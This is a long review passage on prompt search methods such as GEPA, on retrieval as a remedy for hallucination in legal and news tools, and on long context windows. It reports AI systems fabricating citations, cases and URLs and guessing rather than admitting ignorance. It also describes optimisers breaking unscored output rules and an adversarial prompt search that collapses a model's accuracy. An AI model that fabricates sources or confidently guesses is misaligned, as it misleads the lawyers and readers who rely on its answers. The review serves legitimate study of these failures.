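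Their headline figures come from separate test questions, which avoids most of this error. Some remains because their table lists the prompt with the highest test accuracy for each pair of models. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the standard error is about 1 point, and choosing the best prompt this way probably added no more than two or three points to the 80.2%.

Noise also makes the search worse at finding good prompts. Suppose the true accuracies of the 50 prompts vary with a standard deviation of 3 points around 70%. If each prompt is tested on 50 questions, the top-scoring prompt will appear to beat the average prompt by about 16 points, but its true lead will be only 3. With 500 questions, the apparent lead falls to 8 points, but the true lead rises to between 5 and 6.

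### Other models and weaker optimisers

APE's best prompt for reasoning problems began "Let's work this out in a step by step way". With InstructGPT, the OpenAI model APE had optimized it for, the prompt raised accuracy on GSM8K to 43.0%, from 40.7% with the human-written "Let's think step by step." The gain did not transfer to PaLM 2-L, where APE's prompt scored 13 points lower than the human one.

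Prompts transferred better between tests of the same kind. "Take a deep breath", which automated search found using GSM8K, also beat the best human-written prompt on two other maths tests. It scored 95.3% against 87.5% on one and 54.3% against 44.9% on the other.

The success of the search also depends on the model that writes the prompts. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) tested the method with small models as optimisers and found it ineffective. The method still relied on prompts written by people, although it was meant to replace them.

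### GEPA and programs with several prompts

The strongest evidence for prompt search came from *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025). OPRO's optimiser gets little more than a score for each prompt, while GEPA's also gets a record of each attempt, including the model's reasoning, tool results and any error messages. It uses this record to diagnose the failure in words and rewrite the prompt. GEPA tests each new prompt on a small batch of questions. If the new prompt beats the one it was based on, GEPA scores it on the full validation set, which it uses to choose between prompts.

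GEPA keeps every prompt that has the best score on at least one question, unless another prompt does at least as well on every question. It then picks one to revise at random, favouring those that lead on more questions. Whatever helps a prompt solve a few unusual problems can therefore carry over into later prompts, even if that prompt doesn't have the highest average score. In an experiment on four tasks, this method improved on the starting prompts by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the current best prompt.

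Agrawal and colleagues designed GEPA for programs that call a model several times, each time with a different prompt. One such program answers questions from HotpotQA, which need facts from more than one article. It runs a search, summarises what it found, and writes a second search query. The original prompt for that query was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA replaced it with a page of advice on searching for missing information. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the whole region, the model should search for the region.

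The researchers compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights. Both started from Qwen3 8B, a small open model. A rollout is one run of the program on one problem.

| Task | Start | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions across articles) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (checking claims across articles) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
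| PUPA (keeping private details from an outside model) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Average rollouts per task | n/a | 24,000 | 3,936 |

GEPA scored about 6 points higher than GRPO on average, with roughly a sixth of the rollouts. The claim that it needs up to 35 times fewer rollouts comes from IFBench, where it found its best prompt after 678. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average score by 12.2 points, about twice as much as MIPROv2, the leading earlier prompt optimiser.

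Nearly all of GEPA's lead over GRPO comes from HotpotQA and HoVer. Its lead on the other four tasks averages less than 1 point, and GRPO scored clearly higher on AIME. GRPO gained just 1 point on HotpotQA after 24,000 rollouts, so it may have been a weak baseline there. The researchers had GRPO train a small set of added weights to save money, though they report a similar result when it trained the whole model. The starting prompts were very short, so part of GEPA's gain may be what any careful person would have achieved by describing the task properly.

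GEPA can also search for solutions directly. In an early experiment, GPT-4o wrote low-level code for a specialised AMD chip. After up to ten rounds of corrections, its programs used 4.25% of the chip's vector capacity on average. With GEPA, they used 30.5%.

### Tests of GEPA in 2026

Later researchers have reproduced GEPA's gains. Bohe Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, reran GEPA on the same six tasks with Qwen3 8B, and the average score rose from 51.1% to 62.5%. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, set their criteria in advance and tested GEPA, MIPROv2 and a third optimiser, TextGrad. On HotpotQA, the share of exactly correct answers rose by 21 to 34 points.

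These gains may not depend on GEPA's elaborate design. Bohe Chen reduced the search to APE's method from 2022, in which a model sees random examples and proposes a prompt, and the search keeps the prompt if it beats the best so far. With GPT-4.1 Mini, this simple search matched GEPA's average accuracy of about 61% with 55% fewer rollouts, and it cost $7.70 instead of $11.34. GEPA scored 6 points higher on HotpotQA and also did better on LiveBench-Math, while the simple search did better on IFBench, PUPA and HoVer.

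The comparison used one run per method, and Bohe Chen gave the simple search a much larger budget on HoVer after a small one did badly. Still, it suggests that proposing and selecting prompts account for much of the gain, and that reading the record of failures helps mainly with reasoning. The great improvement since 2022 in the models that propose the prompts may matter more than the search algorithm.

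GEPA needs few rollouts, but with too few it often returns the prompt it started with. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), which introduces a competing method, reports that GEPA returned its starting prompt in 86% of 105 runs, and OPRO in 24%. On the study's main model, GEPA's rate was 71% with a budget of 250 but 5% with a budget of 1,000.

Automated search improves a prompt less when the starting prompt is already good. *Reinforced Agent* (2026) used GEPA on a model that reviews another model's tool calls, starting from prompts people had already worked on. Accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.5% on cases where a tool was relevant and from 87.6% to 90.4% where none was. The new prompt was about four and a half times as long as the old one.

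Evidence is mixed on whether prompts found for one model work on another. Agrawal and colleagues found prompts with Qwen3 8B and used them unchanged with GPT-4.1 Mini. Scores rose by 9 points, three quarters of the gain from searching with GPT-4.1 Mini directly. An explanation of a task probably helps most models, unlike a lucky phrase. But *Beyond the Answer* (2026) found prompts for DeepSeek-V3.2 that were excellent on that model and unreliable on others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with hand-written prompts on both tests. Scores such as 61.11% and 91.67% suggest that these tests had only a few dozen questions, so the differences could be partly luck.

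There also doesn't seem to be a general recipe for a good prompt. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (Gong and Wen, 2026) examined about 20,000 records of optimisers changing a prompt. Gong and Wen ran 60 statistical tests of whether a type of change, such as adding examples, was associated with better results on a type of task. Only two results remained significant after correction for the number of tests, both on tasks that require following a sequence of steps. Prompts that told the model to monitor its own reasoning were associated with a gain of about 6 points, and irrelevant material with a loss of about the same size.

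Optimisers can also break rules that the score doesn't measure. Han and Kim's program had to give its answers in a fixed format with valid citations. The new prompts made the model reason before answering, and with a limit of 200 tokens, between 14% and 47% of responses on HotpotQA were cut off before any answer appeared. Accuracy still rose, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens fixed it, and accuracy rose further.

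### Prompt wording and reasoning models

Much of the early gain came from getting a model to write out its steps. The prompt "Let's think step by step" more than doubled PaLM 2-L's accuracy on GSM8K compared with no prompt. Reasoning models write out their steps without being asked, so such prompts should help them less.

Models that have only been pretrained still respond strongly to a few words. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) compared short openings for a model's answer with longer ones found by GEPA. The short openings did better on three mathematics tests, although the search for them used no answer key. For models trained to chat, *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) found that optimising the prompts changed which model ranked first.

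Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on reasoning models in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*. They ran GEPA on DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, starting from one-line prompts, and compared the results with those from a carefully engineered human-written prompt. HotpotQA scores give partial credit for overlapping words.

| Test and model | One-line prompt | Human prompt | GEPA |
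|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek | 81.5 | 79.4 | 80.9 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen | 82.2 | 79.7 | 82.2 |
| MATH-500, DeepSeek | 85.2 | 87.2 | 90.8 |
| MATH-500, Qwen | 82.8 | 86.8 | 90.4 |

On HotpotQA, the one-line prompt did as well as any other, and the human prompt made both models slightly worse. For Qwen, GEPA returned the prompt it had started with. This is consistent with the large gains elsewhere, because the program in the original GEPA experiments had to search for its material. Giummarra and colleagues gave the models ten paragraphs that included the relevant ones, so there was no second search query for a prompt to explain.

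On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, GEPA raised scores by 5.6 and 7.6 points. DeepSeek's new prompt included instructions to give exact values instead of decimals, to write multiple-choice answers in a particular way, and to output only the final answer. A good part of that gain probably came from matching the answer key's conventions. With its new prompt, Qwen finished sooner but processed 63% more tokens per question because the prompt was so long.

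These runs also show selection noise. With DeepSeek on HotpotQA, the best of nine candidates beat the starting prompt by 1.3 points on the 100 validation questions. When Giummarra and colleagues simulated a search among nine equally good prompts, the winner typically appeared to gain 2.6 points, so the observed gain was no evidence of improvement, and it disappeared on new questions. On MATH-500 the gain was 6.0 points. In the simulation for that run, luck produced a gain of more than 4.9 points only 5% of the time, and most of the observed gain remained on new questions.

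Bad wording can still sharply reduce a reasoning model's accuracy. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's objective to search for prompts that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at AIME problems while still containing all the necessary instructions. The most effective prompt added trivia about honey and the Nile. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied the placeholder "<final answer>" instead of filling it in. The wording of output instructions therefore still matters a good deal, even for models that need little advice on how to reason.

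### Tree of thoughts

Another approach is to keep the prompt fixed and search for a better line of reasoning. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested this on the Game of 24, where players make 24 from four numbers using ordinary arithmetic. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9).

In this method, GPT-4 proposes several possible first steps, such as 13 − 9 = 4. In response to further prompts, it judges whether the remaining numbers can still make 24, answering "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The scaffold keeps the five most promising positions and prompts the model for the next step from each. After three steps, the scaffold has either found a solution or failed.

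On 100 fairly hard games, GPT-4 solved 4% when it wrote a single chain of reasoning and 74% when it searched a tree of possible steps. In about 60% of the single chains, the first step made the game unwinnable, and the model had no way to go back.

However, the tree calls the model about 280 times per game by Davidson and colleagues' count, four times for each of about 70 positions. Yao and colleagues also had GPT-4 write 100 separate chains per game and counted a game as solved if any of them was right, which gave a success rate of 49%. This is a fair comparison, since a program can easily check whether a sum comes to 24. The tree's advantage with a more similar number of calls was therefore about 25 points rather than 70.

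Reasoning models have probably taken over most of this job. They can try an approach, see that it fails and try another within one long answer, and reinforcement learning has rewarded them for doing this well. This removes the main weakness that the tree was meant to fix, at least for small puzzles. Researchers are still working on the idea. *Framework of Thoughts* (2026) provides software for building such trees and still uses the Game of 24 as an example. Testing whether the tree adds anything now would require giving the same reasoning model the same number of tokens with and without it.

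### What remains of the promise

The claim that APE matched human prompt writers was accurate for the tasks it was tested on, and later optimisers have often beaten human prompts. The forecast that the gains would continue to scale with larger models was much less accurate. Late 2026 is a generous deadline for that forecast, and GSM8K is a fair measure because Fernando and colleagues used it themselves. In 2023, changing the prompt could raise PaLM 2-L's GSM8K score from 34% to more than 80%. Gong and Wen's five models, including GPT-5.2, averaged 97% on GSM8K and a similar test before any optimisation, which left at most 3 points to gain. Prompt search therefore underdelivered on this measure.

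Giummarra and colleagues define "headroom" as the difference between the score with the current prompt and the score with the best possible prompt. A better model often shrinks the headroom by raising the current prompt's score more than the best prompt's. Agent loops became more valuable as models improved, but a phrase like "Take a deep breath" became less valuable, because models now learn in training the behaviour that the phrase used to bring out.

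Model size alone doesn't determine the gain, though. GEPA improved GPT-4.1 Mini more than the smaller Qwen3 8B on tasks where the starting prompts left out a lot. Prompt search remains useful for programs with several model calls, for unusual output rules, and for models that a developer can't retrain. It needs an automatic way to score answers and enough questions that a prompt is unlikely to come out best by chance. Where those exist, it is cheap to try, at around $10 a task in Bohe Chen's experiments.

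## Retrieval as a cure for hallucination

A language model's weights hold a compressed, patchy record of its training text that ends when training ends, and no prompt wording can supply a fact the model never learned. If a user asks about an obscure court case or this morning's news, the model may still answer fluently, in a tone that doesn't reveal which parts are made up. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets the model work from documents instead of memory.

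### How retrieval works

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system and most later ones work roughly as follows.

1. Software splits the documents into short passages. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each.
2. An encoder, which is a small neural network, turns each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Training gives a question and the passages that answer it similar vectors, even if they have few words in common.
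3. When a user asks a question, an encoder turns the question into a vector too.
4. The software looks for the passages whose vectors match the question's vector best. Engineers call this vector search.
5. The software puts those passages in the prompt along with the question, and the language model writes an answer, often with citations.

To score a match, Lewis and colleagues multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the results. With vectors of only two numbers, a question at (2, 1) and a passage at (2, 0.5) score 2 × 2 + 1 × 0.5 = 4.5, while a passage at (1, 1.5) scores 3.5. The probability that passage z is the right one for question x, written p(z | x), is proportional to e raised to the score. If these are the only two passages, their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27.

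The probability of an answer y is then a sum over the k passages that match best:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ_z p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

Here p(y | x, z) is the probability that the model gives answer y when its prompt contains question x and passage z. Suppose the question is when the US Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*. The model answers "1954" with probability 0.9 given the first passage and 0.2 given the second. The total is 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.2, or about 0.71. A passage that matches the question poorly has little influence on the answer. Most current products skip the sum and put all the passages into one prompt, so any weighting of the passages happens inside the model.

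The system got 44.5% of answers exactly right on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, while a far larger model without access to documents got 34.5%. Lewis and colleagues also had people compare 452 pairs of quiz clues, one written with retrieval and one without. The clue written with retrieval was more factual in 42.7% of pairs, and the clue written without it was more factual in 7.1%. Both were factual in another 17%, and neither was in the remaining third or so.

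### Early evidence from conversation

A year later, Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) at Facebook tested the method on chatbots in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*. They used conversations on topics absent from the training examples, and members of their lab checked 100 replies from each system. Without retrieval, 68.2% of replies contained something false. In one, the chatbot said the French footballer Thierry Henry was born in 1931 and had played for England's youth teams. With retrieval, the rate was between 7.9% and 21.5%, depending on the design.

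Retrieving more passages increased hallucination. The best design hallucinated in 7.9% of replies with five passages and 19.8% with 25. A sample of 100 replies is small, but a 12-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and a second design also did worse with 25 passages. Shuster and colleagues claimed only that retrieval reduces hallucination, as their title says.

### "Hallucination-free" legal research

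Companies that sold the method to lawyers claimed much more. American courts had begun to punish lawyers for filing briefs that cited cases ChatGPT had invented, so a tool that never invented cases had an obvious market. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext said its assistant "does not make up facts". An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, said in February 2024 that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

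Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?* They wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before testing the tools, so they couldn't pick questions that made the tools look bad. Some came from bar exams, some concerned law that differs between courts or had recently changed, and 22 contained a false premise. They checked every answer by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it, and as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no source for its main claims.

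| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column leaves out incomplete answers, so Ask Practical Law AI looks as reliable as Lexis+ AI there, even though it seldom gave a complete answer. It could search only articles by the company's own lawyers, and these articles often didn't cover the question.

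All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 without retrieval. But when Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI did respond, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Westlaw's tool appears to run on GPT-4, so comparing it with GPT-4 is close to comparing one model with and without retrieval. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of retrieval, because Magesh and colleagues told GPT-4 not to hedge. But Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words, which gave them more room for errors.

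Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions, so lawyers may see fewer errors in everyday use. Even so, one answer in six is far above "nearly zero". The companies had made their promises about products already on sale, so spring 2024 is a fair date to judge them, and by then the promises had clearly failed. LexisNexis soon released a new version and explained that "our promise is not perfection", only that the linked citations were free of hallucination. That claim is true if it means that each link leads to a real document.

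### Four ways to fail

An answer can go wrong at several points between the question and the citation.

The search may not find the right passage. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which deals with mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", a different concept with a similar name. Vector search is prone to this error because it matches text by similarity of meaning, and a lawyer often has to identify the legal issue before knowing what to look for.

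The model may also misread a passage that the search found. For example, Westlaw's tool wrote that a court had recognised players' property rights in the online game *Second Life*, when the court was only describing what the defendant, the game's owner, had announced.

Sometimes the retrieved passage is wrong or out of date. When Magesh and colleagues asked about abortion law, Lexis+ AI gave a standard that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. It cited a real case that had not been overturned, but that case described an older one that the Court had since overruled.

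Finally, the model may cite a passage that doesn't support its claim. Lexis+ AI named a "notable" opinion by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, and linked to a real case by a different judge.

The proportions of these failures vary by product. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's, often when the prompt contained relevant documents. A better search engine would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw.

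### The arithmetic of a missed passage

Let r be the chance that the search finds the right passage. Let a be the chance of a wrong answer when it does and b the chance when it doesn't. The total error rate is

E = r × a + (1 − r) × b

Suppose the search finds the passage 85% of the time, and the model is wrong 5% of the time with the passage and 60% of the time without it. The overall error rate is then 0.85 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.60 = 13.25%. If the model would also be wrong 60% of the time without any retrieval, retrieval has removed more than three quarters of the errors. About two thirds of the remaining errors come from the 15% of questions for which the search failed.

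| Change | Total error |
|---|---|
| None | 13.25% |
| Halve errors when the passage is there (5% to 2.5%) | 11.1% |
| Halve the number of missed passages (15% to 7.5%) | 9.1% |
| Halve errors when the passage is missing (60% to 30%) | 8.75% |
| Always find the passage | 5% |
| Decline to answer whenever the passage is missing | 4.25%, with 15% of questions unanswered |

Halving how often the model is wrong after a failed search is the most effective of the three halvings, though halving search failures comes very close. Perfect search would still leave the 5% error rate. Declining to answer when the search fails would leave fewer errors than perfect search, but it gives up the 6% of questions the model would have answered correctly from memory. It also requires the model to recognize that the passage is missing.

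The ranking depends on the numbers used. Most of the errors in Westlaw's tool are in reasoning, so its value of a would be larger, and better reading might be the most useful improvement. The formula also doesn't account for whether a passage is true, so a search that finds an outdated ruling counts as a success.

### Tests of AI search on the news

News suits retrieval because the facts are newer than the model. In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave eight AI search tools an excerpt from each article, and asked them to identify its headline, publisher, date and web address. The researchers used only excerpts that brought up the original article in the first three results of an ordinary Google search.

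*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, reports that AI search tools answered more than 60% of 1,600 queries wrongly. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles, expressed doubt about 15 and never declined to answer. Grok 3 linked to error pages in 154 of its 200 answers. Some publishers block AI companies from reading their sites, which explains why a tool might not find an article but does not justify a made-up URL.

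Few people use a chatbot to trace quotations, and the Tow Center ran each query only once. A few months later, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), that used real audience questions, such as why the United States had bombed Yemen. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 such questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They rated 2,709 answers and found a significant problem in 45% of them.

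That figure covers more than hallucination, since it includes missing context and opinions presented as facts. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31% of answers, and 20% had significant problems with accuracy. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while the other three were below 25%. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a joke from a satirical radio programme as evidence. Its link for the joke led to a video from a British newspaper.

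The broadcasters have an interest in the outcome, because they want AI companies to pay more attention to how assistants use their work. But their study also found improvement. The share of answers in the BBC's results with significant problems fell to 37%, from 51% in a similar test the BBC had run some months earlier. Neither study tested the same assistants with search switched off, so neither can show whether retrieval helped.

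### Tests from 2026

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) did make that comparison, in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. On each of 14 days in February 2026, they generated multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC reporting in six languages, 2,100 in total, and put them to six chatbots. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0% and GPT-5 85.0%. When they switched off web search for some of the models, accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. Random guessing among five options would score 20%, so the models could infer a good deal without search, but retrieval removed most of the remaining errors.

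These scores are a best case, because the questions came with answer options and BBC stories are easy to find on the web. When the researchers also asked the questions without options on one day, average accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%. All the models did worst in Hindi, partly because they often relied on English sources rather than Hindi ones. For example, a BBC Hindi article reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while the English sources the models found gave 10% to 12%.

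Suzgun and colleagues had three language models sort the 1,497 errors by cause. In 38.8% of cases, the chatbot had found nothing useful. In another 32.7%, it had found a source on the right topic but with different details, as with the sailors. Only 3.3% of errors came from misreading the right source. By this count, failed searches caused 71.5% of errors, close to the two thirds in the worked example above.

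The chatbots were much less reliable when a question contained a small falsehood. Models that scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions scored 19% to 70% on these, and accepted the false detail up to 64% of the time. Chatbots did better in a test by the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. The testers put 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia to six chatbots and four search engines. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

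One question in the NPR test asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv, when it was Russia that had shelled it (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). A chatbot that searches for a famous lie is likely to find articles that debunk it, but no one has written an article correcting a detail that a user has just misremembered. This may explain why the two tests came out so differently.

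*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is the hardest of the recent tests. It starts with 950 questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and continues each conversation for two more rounds. Outside programming, models must cite a source for each factual claim, and a program looks up the source to check that it exists and supports the claim. For programming, the program checks for invented software packages and functions.

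| Share of claims or answers hallucinated | Claude Opus 4.5 | with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Claude's average hallucination rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter, but Claude did slightly worse at programming with search, and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal cases. Between 3% and 20% of the false references in a first answer appeared again later in the conversation. Similarly, earlier mistakes in the prompt lead agents to make new ones.

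Search did more to prevent invented sources than to make the models describe real ones correctly. On research questions, it cut the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a bad reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, but cut the share that the cited source didn't support only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Fan and colleagues suspect that the models often couldn't open PDFs, the format of most research papers, and so filled in the details from a title or summary. The checker is also imperfect, agreeing with human reviewers on 87.9% of judgements about whether a source supported a claim.

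Models seem to invent much less when all the material is at hand. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) had models explore supplied databases, such as hospital records, and report what they found. Most of the models tested made no claims that the data couldn't support, and the rest made them in less than 5% of their findings on average. In one recurring error, a model asked the database for only part of a patient's medication list and filled in the rest with drugs that doctors usually prescribe for the condition.

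### Rewards for guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of them at OpenAI, argue that models guess instead of admitting gaps in their knowledge because training and testing reward guesses. Pretraining produces some errors for statistical reasons, because a model can't always tell a true statement from a false one that looks like it. An obscure person's birthday, for instance, follows no pattern that a model could learn. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. On such a test, a model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing.

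Suppose that a wrong answer costs c points. A guess with probability p of being right is worth p − c × (1 − p) on average, so it pays only if

p > c / (1 + c)

If a test deducts 1 point for a wrong answer, a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and if the test deducts 3 points, when it is more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues want the designers of the main existing tests to adopt similar penalties. They expect additional hallucination tests to help little while the tests that dominate the rankings still reward guessing.

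On this account, hallucination comes from a tendency to guess, whereas the sellers of retrieval attributed it to missing knowledge that documents could supply. If the account is right, retrieval gives a model fewer occasions to guess, but the model will still guess whenever the search fails. In the formula above, retrieval raises r, while a change in incentives lowers b.

The news tests support Kalai and colleagues on this point. Most of the tools in the Tow Center's test were more likely to give a wrong answer than to admit a limitation. In the EBU's study, the assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in the BBC's earlier round. Fan and colleagues found that models were more likely to decline questions about invented artworks and papers than about real but obscure ones. An obscure paper leaves some trace in the training data, which may be enough to make a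 guess worthwhile.

Models still vary enormously in how often they guess. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, the testing firm Artificial Analysis counts the questions a model failed to answer correctly and reports the share it got wrong instead of declining to answer. That share was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, according to the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026). *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. A model that knows more fails on fewer questions, so it has fewer occasions to guess. The rates don't apply to assistants with web search, which can look up much of what they don't know.

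The worked example shows how much this could matter when a search fails. Suppose the 60% error rate in that case comes from a model that knows 40% of the answers from memory and guesses at the rest. If the model guessed at only 59% of the questions it didn't know, the total error would fall from 13.25% to about 9.6%. If it guessed at only 4% of them, the total error would be about 4.6%, lower than a perfect search would achieve.

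But guessing doesn't explain every error. Westlaw's tool often had a relevant case in its prompt and got the ruling backwards. Misreading a court's decision doesn't necessarily make a model uncertain, so a penalty for wrong answers would help only if the model could detect that its reading was doubtful.

### Searching more than once

The early systems searched once and answered with whatever they found. In 2021, Shuster and colleagues had already tried a second search that used the system's draft reply as the query. Newer designs leave more of the decisions to the model. *Corrective* retrieval checks whether the passages are good enough and searches elsewhere if they aren't. *Adaptive* retrieval chooses how much to search based on how hard the question is. In *agentic* retrieval, the model is an agent whose main tool is a search engine. It writes a query, reads the results and decides whether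 to search again. *Characterising and Analysing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Techniques* (2026), a survey of the field, includes all three. Developers can also skip the search and put a whole collection of documents in the prompt, if the context window is long enough.

A second search could in principle find most of the passages that the first one missed. If it found 85% of them, the system would find the right passage 97.75% of the time, and the total error in the example would fall from 13.25% to 6.2%. But when one search fails on a question, the next is likely to fail too. If the second search found only a third of the missed passages, the error would be 10.5%.

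The model also has to detect when it needs to search again, which is easy when a search returns nothing but hard when the results look right. In almost a third of the errors that Suzgun and colleagues examined, the chatbot had a plausible source on the correct topic, and the source contained no sign that another search was needed.

The checking program in *HalluHard* also searches repeatedly. It retrieves up to five sources at a time, checks whether they settle the claim, and rewrites its query if they don't, for up to five rounds. It agreed with human reviewers on 87.9% of claims, compared with 81.8% for an older checker that always runs a fixed number of searches and reads only the short extracts on the results page. The test covered about 120 claims, so the two checkers differed by roughly seven claims. The improvement may also come more from reading whole documents than from deciding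 when to stop searching.

### Help and cure

Three of these studies ran the same model with and without retrieval.

| Test | Errors without retrieval | Errors with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Shuster and colleagues, conversation | 68.2% | 7.9% to 21.5% |
| Suzgun and colleagues, multiple-choice news questions | 39% to 49% | 3% to 11% |
| Fan and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| Fan and colleagues, GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8% | 38.2% |

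The studies count errors differently, so the rows can't be compared, but retrieval helps in every row, usually a great deal. Few methods have such consistent evidence over five years and several generations of models. Retrieval would count as a success if its sellers had promised only fewer errors.

Retrieval has come close to a cure for factual questions with short, undisputed answers. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search gets 95.1% right on SimpleQA, a set of difficult questions of this kind, and that about 3% of the test's own answers are probably wrong, so there is little left to gain. The promise to lawyers was about long answers to disputed questions, with a citation for every point, and error rates on those are still high.

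The remaining errors also take longer to catch. A lawyer can expose an invented case in a minute by looking it up. When the case is real but the tool has misstated what the court decided, the lawyer has to read the ruling, which is the work the tool was supposed to save.

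## Very long context as memory

Between 2023 and 2025, AI companies announced context windows of up to 100 million tokens. Some promised that a model would need no search engine, because its prompt could hold a whole library, and that it would have something like a memory, because the prompt could hold every past conversation.

### Why context was short

A transformer relates the words of a text to one another in a step called attention. As three.dev's *How the memory for a million tokens shrank 150,000 times* (2026) explains, the model computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. It then compares each token's query with the key of every earlier token. The higher the resulting score, the more of the earlier token's value the model takes in. In "river bank", comparing "bank" with "river" produces a high score, so the model treats "bank" as the edge of a river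 and not as a business.

The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. Each time the model performs the step, a text of n tokens needs about n²/2 comparisons, or 500,000 for a thousand tokens and 500 billion for a million. Until 2022, standard software also held the whole table of scores in memory at once. A method called FlashAttention removed that need by working through the table in small blocks, but the model still has to make the comparisons.

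The keys and values also take up memory. They don't change once the model has computed them, and every later token needs them, so the software stores them for the rest of the conversation. A transformer has many layers, and each layer runs several attentions side by side, called heads. The storage for one token is

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. Take a model with 70 billion parameters (another word for weights), 80 layers, 8 key-value heads of size 128, and 2 bytes per number:

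2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

Meta's Llama 2 70B needs about 0.33 MB per token to store keys and values, or about 328 GB for a million tokens. An H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips, has 80 GB of memory, so a single conversation of that length would fill more than four of them, not counting the model's weights. Llama 2 70B was already designed to save memory. The largest model in the first Llama series stored separate keys and values for 64 heads and needed eight times as much.

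### How the windows grew

A model trained on short texts does badly on long ones partly because long texts contain distances between tokens that were absent from its training. Researchers changed how the network represents those distances. ALiBi lowers the attention scores of tokens that are further back, and YaRN rescales positions so that a long text falls within the range used in training. Developers then usually train the model a little more on long texts.

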